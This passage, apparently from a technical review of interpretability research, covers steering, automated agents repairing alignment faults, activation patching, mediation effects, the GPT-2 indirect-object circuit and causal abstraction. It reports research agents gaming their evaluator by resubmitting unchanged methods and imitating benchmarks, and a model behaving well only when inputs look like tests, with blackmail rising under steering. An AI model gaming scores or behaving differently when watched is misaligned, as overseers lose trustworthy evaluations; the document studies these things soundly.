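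The comparison with LoRA is loose because the concepts and layers were different. Prompting also scored higher than before, which suggests that the new concepts were easier to work into a reply. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so they showed that some features work well for steering, but an engineer who needs a particular concept may not find a suitable feature. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in production.

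When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their influence on the output, steering worked almost as well, so features chosen only because their activity matched a tag usually did affect the model as the tag suggested. This result is harder to reconcile with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detected a concept had not helped. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop the concepts that had no good match.

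### Repairs found by trial and error

If only results matter, a developer could let a computer try many repairs and keep the best-scoring one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that uses fine-tuning to reduce faults such as flattery and political bias, with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this approach on ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training program, passed it to a monitor that checked for cheating, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, using its own results and those of the other agents.

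Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved,

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling at one test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

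The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for flattery to 96 per cent for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For deception, it was 82 per cent. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always improved behaviour in simulated conversations run by an auditing program. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

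For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic puts the human researchers' figure for deception at 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 monitored runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark.

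This procedure did not require an explanation of the faulty model. The agents began with a description of the fault, the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, and the evaluator assessed only the model's behaviour. Each agent had to write down the motivation for its method before training, and a monitor checked that this document matched the code. But the agent did not have to show that it was right about why the model misbehaved, and a method based on a mistaken theory would have received the same score.

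However, the scores alone don't rule out that the winning methods used knowledge about internals. The rules allowed any kind of intervention in training, including one aimed at particular activations, and the literature the agents read may have contained methods inspired by interpretability research. The experiment shows that a search can find and test good repairs without anyone first explaining the fault. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures, for which good benchmarks exist.

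### What a passed test rules out

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task transfers to the real goal only if the proxy rules out internal structures that would succeed on it but fail elsewhere. Their example is probes built from sparse autoencoders, which failed on unfamiliar data. They think the probes failed because the training data was compatible with several representations and didn't determine which features should generalise.

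Google DeepMind concedes part of this, warning that researchers who optimise hard for a proxy will end up fitting its quirks. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers keep trying to disprove their own results with new tests and replace a proxy that stops tracking the goal. Joshi and colleagues would rather state in advance which assumptions the result depends on. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a researcher can then know before deployment that a vector for sentiment may also shift the topic. This is better than discovering the problem by accident, although the case for it would be stronger if somebody had used the theory to predict the failure of the autoencoder probes.

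Does the objection show that people need an explanation, or only that they need broader tests? Suppose that training could leave a model in either of two states. Let t be 1 when an input looks like a test and 0 when it doesn't, and let Y be 1 when the model behaves well:

State A: Y = 1

State B: Y = t

If every input in the proxy task looks like a test, a model in either state gets a perfect score. Joshi and colleagues are right that the score can't show which state the model is in. But a single input with t = 0 would show this, and anyone can run that input without examining the activations. Joshi and colleagues also count stress tests among the evidence that can rule out alternatives. The automated repairs are consistent with this, since optimising one benchmark gave no general improvement and optimising several did. The objection is therefore a reason to require evidence that separates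 the possibilities, but that evidence need not include an explanation.

Sometimes testers can't easily produce the input they need. In the evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, Anthropic's researchers couldn't easily write inputs with t = 0, so in effect they changed the model's representation of t. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from zero to roughly 8 per cent.

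This required knowing which direction represented the idea of a test, but little else about the network. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Side effects remain a worry, since some of the steering made the model resort to blackmail more often, while several other vectors stopped it from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail.

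Broader testing can also miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 randomly chosen inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. They can use fewer only if they have some idea which inputs to try, and an explanation could provide one. An explanation could also help someone who plans to edit the model later, because models that behave identically can respond differently to the same edit, as the max and min networks did.

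### Explanations that lead to corrections

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a research agenda between these positions. Its goal is a system that specialists such as doctors could use without knowing how neural networks work. A doctor would ask about a model's behaviour, receive an explanation in medical terms and order a correction. The agenda's eight research questions follow the steps of this process: turning the doctor's question into testable hypotheses about the model's internals, locating the components responsible, editing them and verifying the outcome.

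In Barez's announcement of the agenda, the results of interventions are the ground truth for interpretability. An explanation is good if experts can use it to find errors that automated tools can then fix. Sounding plausible or doing well on a proxy task isn't enough. Google DeepMind is content with a repair that works, even if no one understands the model. Barez wants the explanation too, because he considers interpretability incomplete unless it gives people more power over the model.

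But a successful correction doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was true. The variable W in the previous section could switch an output on even though it played no part in ordinary outputs. A doctor who had been told that W produced those outputs could get the change she asked for and still misunderstand the model. Barez's proposal partly guards against this by requiring the system to predict an edit's side effects too. A false explanation may well lead to the right main effect, but it is less likely to lead to correct predictions of the side effects.

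To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers would have to try the same correction without it, for instance by fine-tuning the model on the doctor's complaint alone. If that worked equally well, the doctor might still value the explanation, but the repair would not have depended on it. Barez's agenda includes plans for experiments and baselines, but it doesn't yet report such a comparison.

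## Measuring what a single component contributes

Anyone who plans to correct a network's behaviour by editing one part of it needs to estimate how much that part contributes to the behaviour. Most researchers use activation patching. They run the network on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. The theory comes from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that divides a treatment's effect among the paths by which it reaches the outcome.

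### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) discusses a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may also affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference between the outcome with and without it when patients take as much aspirin as they like. Part of this effect may be direct, and the rest is indirect, passing through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

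A researcher can find a drug's direct effect by giving everyone the same dose of aspirin and comparing patients who take the drug with those who don't. The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding a variable constant can't stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as she would have taken with it. Any improvement must then be due to the aspirin.

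This experiment is rarely possible with patients, since nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. But researchers can run the same network under both conditions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), with the prompt in place of the drug and a neuron or attention head in place of the aspirin. They used it to find the components through which a prompt produced gender-biased output, and concluded that some of these components worked fairly independently of one another.

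### Patching in both directions

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with a three-run experiment on two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and record the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and note the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue from there.

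If the output moves towards "Paris", the inserted activation was enough to cause the shift in that context. The researcher then repeats the third run for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Researchers usually measure the effect as a change in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities.

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. Denoising, the method described above, restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse by running the clean prompt and overwriting one activation with its corrupted value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention among the other names for patching. The replacement can be zero or an average, as well as a value from another prompt.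 *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) counts all three as counterfactuals.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They gave it a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first block of neurons with its output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third block instead also changed the answer, so any one of the three is enough to produce "vacuum cleaner" in the rain run. Noising would be needed to test whether the network could still recognise a vacuum cleaner without one of them.

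Patching a head affects everything later in the network that depends on it. To find out whether the head affects the output directly or through another head, researchers can patch a single connection. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) explains this with a component A that affects B both directly and through C. Overwriting A measures its total effect on B. Changing only the value that A passes to B, while C still receives the original value, measures the direct effect. Path patching extends this to any chosen set of paths.

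Patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For a component with activation f,

estimated effect = (gradient of the output measure at f) · (f on the other prompt − f on this prompt).

This formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. It is useful for choosing which components to patch properly.

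### Two directions, two quantities

It's natural to think of noising and denoising as two ways to measure the same thing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they estimate different quantities. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. M(x) is the component's activation on the clean prompt, and Y(x′, M(x)) is the output when the network runs on x′ with M set to its clean value. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

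PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′).

Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect,

NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)).

The difference between the two is the interaction between M and everything that bypasses it:

INT = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′),

NIE = PIE + INT.

There is also a pure direct effect, PDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′), which is how much of the prompt's effect survives when M is stuck at its corrupted value. Pearl's example is a manufacturer that removes the headache and wants to know whether the drug still works. The total effect, TE = Y(x) − Y(x′), then has three parts:

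TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this decomposition in 2013. Its terms are easy to confuse because Pearl's "natural indirect effect" withholds the treatment, which makes it the PIE in these formulas. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) gives "natural" and "pure" as two names for that quantity. When a paper reports a "natural indirect effect", readers have to check which prompt the rest of the network was running on.

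The max and min networks from the first section show how much the two measures can differ. M and B are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted input.

| Network | PIE (denoising) | PDE | INT | NIE (noising) | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = min(M, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an engineer plans to remove M to stop the max network from producing a 1. The engineer can correctly predict from the NIE of zero that removing M alone won't work. Denoising, however, gives M the highest possible score, because restoring M alone brings back the output.

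In the min network, denoising gives M a score of zero because restoring M has no effect unless B is restored too. M still carries half of what the network needs, so an engineer who relied on that score and removed M to save computation would lose the output entirely, as the NIE of 1 correctly predicts. The network is a counterexample to the suggestion in *PatchLens* that if denoising leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else.

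Pearl gives a medical example much like the min network. A patient takes aspirin only if she is on a drug, and the drug works for her only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for her, neither the pure direct effect nor the pure indirect effect is above zero. The treatment still cures her, and the whole effect comes from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

Noising is therefore the right measure when M is the only thing removed. Epidemiologists have a similar measure for harmful exposures such as smoking. Peña describes it as comparing people as they are with the same people if they kept smoking but the mediator took the value it would have had without smoking. He concludes that each existing measure of indirect effects suits only some cases.

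Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show where interaction comes from. Let δ_M be the change in M's output when the prompt switches from corrupted to clean, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses M. Then

INT ≈ δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's activations. These measure how much the slope in one direction changes as one moves in another. The expression is zero if the switch of prompts leaves M or its bypass unchanged, or if the later layers respond in a straight line. When M and B are 0 or 1, max(M, B) is the same as M + B − MB, and min(M, B) is the same as MB. The coefficients of MB, −1 and 1, are the interactions in the table. The slope of M + B − MB with respect to M is 1 − B, which is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Attribution patching would therefore agree with noising if the researcher took the gradient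 in the clean run, and with denoising if she took it in the corrupted run.

How much this matters depends on the network and the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by both measures and scored how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order. The score was 0.996 on a task of matching verbs to their subjects, but 0.15 in a test on GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in one on the larger GPT-2 XL. Interaction was close to zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. Researchers like to test methods on such networks because they already know the right answer, but a method can do well there without being tested on much interaction.

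### How GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object

Researchers have studied these interactions most closely in a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

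A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and pass on where |
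| Induction | 4 | Do the same by using the output of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Keep the Name Movers from attending to "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and make it less likely |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Their corrupted prompts replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated. They first patched each head's direct paths to the output and found three heads whose corruption greatly lowered the logit difference and two whose corruption raised it. To check what the first three did, they calculated from the weights what each would write if it attended to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95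 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They then patched the paths leading into these three heads, the Name Movers, and found the S-Inhibition heads. They repeated the step to find the earlier classes of heads.

Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once to see whether they had missed any. They set each head's output to its average over the three-name prompts, because later layers may depend on a head's usual output and setting heads to zero had given noisy results. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching with the three heads removed, they found other heads copying the name, and they called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. They suspect that GPT-2 learned to tolerate such losses because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

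Removing the three heads that contribute most directly to this behaviour would therefore hardly weaken it. Wang and colleagues described those heads correctly, but a developer couldn't have predicted this result from their description alone.

### Faithful circuits that leave something out

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it, which gives a score called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues switched off only attention heads and left the blocks of neurons alone. The 26 heads in their circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

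High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains everything the network uses. In the max network, a circuit consisting of M alone is perfectly faithful, since M produces the right output without B. But removing M from this circuit destroys the output, while removing M from the network changes nothing. Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness to catch such cases. Write F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit and N for the whole network. For every group of heads K in the circuit,

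|F(C without K) − F(N without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit should respond to damage as the network does. A third test, minimality, requires that every head in the circuit should matter at least when some other heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference and the full circuit within 0.46, so the simpler one was more faithful. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. The full circuit passed those checks, but it too failed when they used a search program to find the most damaging groups. In the worst case they found, the circuit and the network differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They couldn't test every group, since 26 heads form about 67 million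 of them.

Faithfulness is evidence about how a network behaves when everything outside the circuit is switched off. An engineer is more likely to remove a few of the circuit's heads and leave the rest of the network intact, and completeness is the relevant test for that case.

The circuit was more useful for predicting what the model does with new inputs. It depends on detecting a repeated name, so a text that repeats both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They admit that somebody could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

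### The two measures on the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the circuit's heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair again used three unrelated names. The numbers below are changes in logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Gain from restoring it in the corrupted run (PIE) | Loss from corrupting it in the clean run (NIE) | Interaction (INT) |
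|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6, Name Mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L10H10, Backup Name Mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| L8H6, S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| L5H5, Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L3H0, Duplicate Token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| L10H7, Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

The Name Movers resemble M in the max network. Restoring L9H9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but the rest of the network makes up for most of its loss. Although L9H6 copies the right name, corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.47, so removing it would make the model slightly better at the task.

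The Induction and Duplicate Token heads resemble M in the min network. Their signal that a name has been repeated has no effect when the other heads are processing three different names, but the clean run depends on it. Ranking heads by PIE therefore drops most of these heads from the circuit. Ranking by NIE places L9H9 twelfth among the 144 heads and L9H6 almost last.

The choice of corrupted prompt can hide these differences. When the researchers replaced individual names with similar ones and kept the rest of the prompt's structure, interaction fell sharply and the two rankings became nearly the same. However, neither ranking would then have identified the heads that detect repetition. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was also larger than its average size, so a head's average score may be a poor guide to what it does on a particular sentence.

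### Changing several components at once

An engineer who finds that removing one component isn't enough may want to remove several. She can't add up their scores. The effect of corrupting two components A and B together is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the interaction between the two. In the max network, M and B each have an NIE of zero, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so xINT is 1. In the min network, each has an NIE of 1, and removing both still lowers the output by only 1, so xINT is −1. (The signs are the reverse of those for INT, which is negative when M's bypass can replace it.) With more than two components, there is a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on.

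Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a case of the first kind in GPT-2 small's neuron blocks, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Removing the block in layer 1 lowered their measure of success by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

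In the indirect-object circuit, corrupting the S-Inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and corrupting the Negative Name Mover L10H7 raises it by 1.25. Adding these effects suggests that corrupting both heads would change almost nothing, but their interaction is 0.63, so the logit difference falls by about 0.6. A plausible reason is that the negative head, like the Name Movers, depends on S-Inhibition to find the right name. If corrupting L8H6 makes the negative head attend to the wrong name, then corrupting the negative head as well raises the logit difference less.

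Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. Once those 26 were corrupted, corrupting the other 118 therefore raised the logit difference by about 1.07. This means that, with the circuit corrupted, the heads outside it were on balance pushing the model towards the wrong name.

These measurements also give only partial support to the idea that backup heads compensate for missing Name Movers. If a head does compensate, corrupting it should do more harm after the Name Movers are removed than before. This is clearly true of L11H2. Corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network but lowers it by 0.24 after the Name Movers are corrupted. The effect of corrupting L10H2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31. But Wang and colleagues identified four of the eight backup heads as behaving most like Name Movers,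 and three of those four barely respond to the loss of the Name Movers.

The signs of the heads' individual interactions also don't show which heads are responsive. L11H2 responds but has an INT of almost exactly zero, while L10H10 doesn't respond and has an INT of −0.37. A negative INT indicates that a component matters less when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, but it doesn't identify which other component takes its place.

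Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise researchers to measure and report interaction rather than look for a method that eliminates it. A large interaction is a sign that a component's score depends on the prompt, or that testing components one at a time will miss something. Only a search through combinations of components is guaranteed to account for it fully, and a large model has too many combinations to search. To reduce the number, they suggest first grouping components by function. The seven classes in the indirect-object circuit have only 128 combinations, while the individual heads have 67 million. Grouping works only if the members of a class behave alike, which the backup heads don't, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other circuits may not divide into such distinct classes.

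An engineer who has already decided which components to change doesn't need to calculate any of these terms. She can corrupt the whole set at once in the clean run and measure the result, which takes no more compute than corrupting one component. The scores for single components and the interactions between them are useful earlier, for deciding which sets to try.

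## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

An indirect effect shows how much a component changes the output, but not what the component computes. To explain that too, Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm by which GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object. If a network carries out such an algorithm, an engineer can use it to predict the effect of changing one of the steps. But different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so correct answers alone don't show that the network uses the proposed one. Causal abstraction tests the intermediate steps. A researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, makes corresponding interventions in the algorithm and the network, and checks whether they respond in the same way.

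### Matching an algorithm to a network

In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues studied when two causal models with different variables can both describe the same system accurately. One model might describe the bits in a computer's memory, and the other the program the computer is running. Beckers and Halpern (2019) examined a stricter relation, in which each variable of the simpler model corresponds to its own cluster of variables in the detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues applied this theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They had to extend it because the clusters can't overlap, and a network often spreads several concepts over the same neurons.

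To run a test, a researcher needs an alignment between the algorithm and the network. The alignment assigns a set of components to each of the algorithm's variables and leaves aside any components that the algorithm ignores. It also states how to translate the activations of each set into a value of the variable. Let i be an intervention on the network N, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm A. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

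τ(state of N after i) = state of A after ω(i)

for every intervention that the alignment covers. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

The translation usually discards detail. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to ignoring some components, merging others into a single variable, and merging some of the values that a variable can take. An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows why merging values is useful. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a crimson target, and it pecks. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, an engineer who wants to change a behaviour needs an algorithm whose variables distinguish only the differences that affect that behaviour.

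Researchers can work out how activations translate into values of an intermediate variable by running the same inputs through the algorithm and the network. If the variable equals 9 on some input, the activations of the network components aligned with it on that input translate to 9. The alignment fails if two inputs produce the same activations in those components but different values of the variable. Activations that no input produces have no translation, so researchers can't use the algorithm to predict their effects.

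### Swapping an intermediate result

The Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The network has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, and always gives the right total. A researcher suspects that it follows this algorithm:

S1 = first + second

output = S1 + third

She thinks that L3 holds S1, L1 holds the third number and L2 does nothing. On the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes S1 = 1 + 3 = 4 and outputs 4 + 5 = 9. On [4, 5, 6], it computes S1 = 4 + 5 = 9 and outputs 9 + 6 = 15. If she replaces S1 in the first run with its value from the second, the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14. She then copies the value of L3 from the network's run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5]. If the network also outputs 14, she has some evidence that L3 holds S1.

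This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It uses the same operation as activation patching, but the output has to match a particular prediction instead of merely moving. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed:

accuracy = (swaps where network and algorithm give the same output) / (swaps tried).

Suppose the researcher is wrong, and L3 holds only the first number while L2 holds the second. The network still adds every set of three numbers correctly. Copying L3 now moves only the first number, so five swaps might give these results.

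| Run that receives L3 | Run that supplies L3 | Algorithm's output | Network's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | No |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | No |
| [2, 3, 1] | [6, 3, 4] | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | Yes |
| [6, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 1] | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | Yes |
| [1, 3, 5] | [2, 3, 1] | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 | Yes |

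The interchange intervention accuracy is 3/5, or 60 per cent, although the network's ordinary accuracy is 100 per cent. The result depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. If she had used only pairs with the same second number, her false hypothesis would have scored 100 per cent. The hypothesis predicts that every swap in the table will change the output. When it predicts no change, even a component with no effect passes, so a high score on a test full of such swaps is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

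The test can also detect duplicated information. In the max network from the first section, M and B both copy the input x, and Y = max(M, B). Suppose someone proposes that Y copies a variable V = x, and that M alone holds V. Copying M = 1 into a run with x = 0 gives Y = 1, as predicted. Copying M = 0 into a run with x = 1 should give Y = 0, but B keeps Y at 1, so accuracy on the two swaps is 50 per cent. Aligning V with M and B together makes both swaps succeed.

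Researchers can try every possible swap only in small networks. Geiger and colleagues built one that compares two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate comparisons and 531,441 swaps of both at once. The network passed all of them, as its designers intended. In a language model, researchers have to test a sample of swaps and report the average result. Earlier work by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead measured the largest disagreement between two models, which is a more cautious standard when a single bad edit would be harmful.

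### Searching for the right directions

In the sum example, the researcher guessed that one neuron held S1. Often no single neuron holds a variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs 1 only if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs tilted by 20 degrees:

a₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

a₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output layer undoes the tilt, adds x₁ to x₂, and outputs 1 if the total is 2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher wants to copy x₁ from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1). Both inputs would then be 1, so the output should be 1. Copying the neuron a₁ gives a total of about 1.77, so the output stays at 0. If she first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, one of the new coordinates is exactly x₁. Copying that coordinate gives a total of 2, so the output becomes 1.

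In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, learns it as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a position in the text, a variable of the algorithm, and a number of coordinates, k, that might hold the variable.
2. Start with any rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the activations from both runs.
4. Replace k coordinates in one run with their values from the other, rotate back, and let the later layers continue.
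5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's answer. Keep the network's weights fixed.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the search.

A later version, boundless distributed alignment search, also learns how many coordinates to swap. When Geiger's group trained a network on the shapes task instead of building one by hand, the algorithm was not visible in its weights, but the search found a rotation under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

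A linear probe also picks out a set of directions, but it is trained only to predict the concept's value. Distributed alignment search is trained on the effects of swaps, which are closer to what an engineer cares about. However, the search can return any direction that produces the algorithm's answers, including one that the network doesn't normally use.

### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is correct. Researchers replace the activation of a supposedly irrelevant component with its activation on a random input. If a component supposedly holds a variable, they replace its activation with one from another input that gives the variable the same value.

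Under the original hypothesis, L3 affects the output only through S1, which is 4 for the input [1, 3, 5]. The researcher can therefore replace L3's value with its value from a run on [2, 2, 9], where S1 is also 4. She can take L1 from [7, 0, 5], which has the same third number, and L2 from any input, such as [8, 6, 1]. If the hypothesis is right, the output will still be 9. If L3 instead holds the first number and L2 the second, the output will be 2 + 6 + 5 = 13. In a deeper network, the procedure works back from the output and replaces what passes along every connection. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the replacements.

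Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. The algorithm only determines which inputs count as equivalent. In the example, every replacement for L3 has S1 = 4, so scrubbing can't show what the network would do if S1 became 9. Scrubbing may be enough for someone who wants to know which information the network ignores, but someone who plans to change S1 should test swaps that change it.

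### Erasure and steering as tests of small algorithms

Other methods fit the same scheme with simpler algorithms. In Geiger and colleagues' account, LIME compares two models with only an input and an output, so it gives no information about the steps between them. Mediation analysis adds one variable between the input and the output.

For concept erasure, as in amnesic probing, the algorithm has an input, an output and a switch. The switch is 0 when the network runs normally, and the algorithm then gives the network's usual output. The switch is 1 when a researcher has erased the concept, and the algorithm then gives the failure she expects. For example, a network that captions pictures should make mistakes about dogs after she erases "dog", but caption everything else as before. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network only if erasure causes the expected failure and no others. Because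 the algorithm has no variable for the concept itself, a successful test shows that the network uses the concept but not how.

Steering needs the extended theory because its result depends on the existing activations. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that transform the rule for computing a component, but they require a separate variable to behave as if someone could set it. In particular, setting it a second time should replace the first setting. Setting the coordinate along a vector to a fixed value meets this requirement, but adding the vector doesn't, because adding it twice moves the activations twice as far.

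On any one prompt, though, adding a vector has the same effect as setting that coordinate to some new value, so a researcher can still compare the result with what a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose the proposal is that a chat model refuses requests whose harmfulness, H, is above 3, and that a certain vector raises H by 2. Steering should then make the model refuse requests with H between 1 and 3, which it previously answered, while it should still answer requests with H below 1. A vector that makes the model refuse every request would fail this test, even though it controls refusal.

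### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. The tasks include the indirect-object sentences from the previous section, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Entrants upload their results, and the organisers score them on test data that the entrants can't see.

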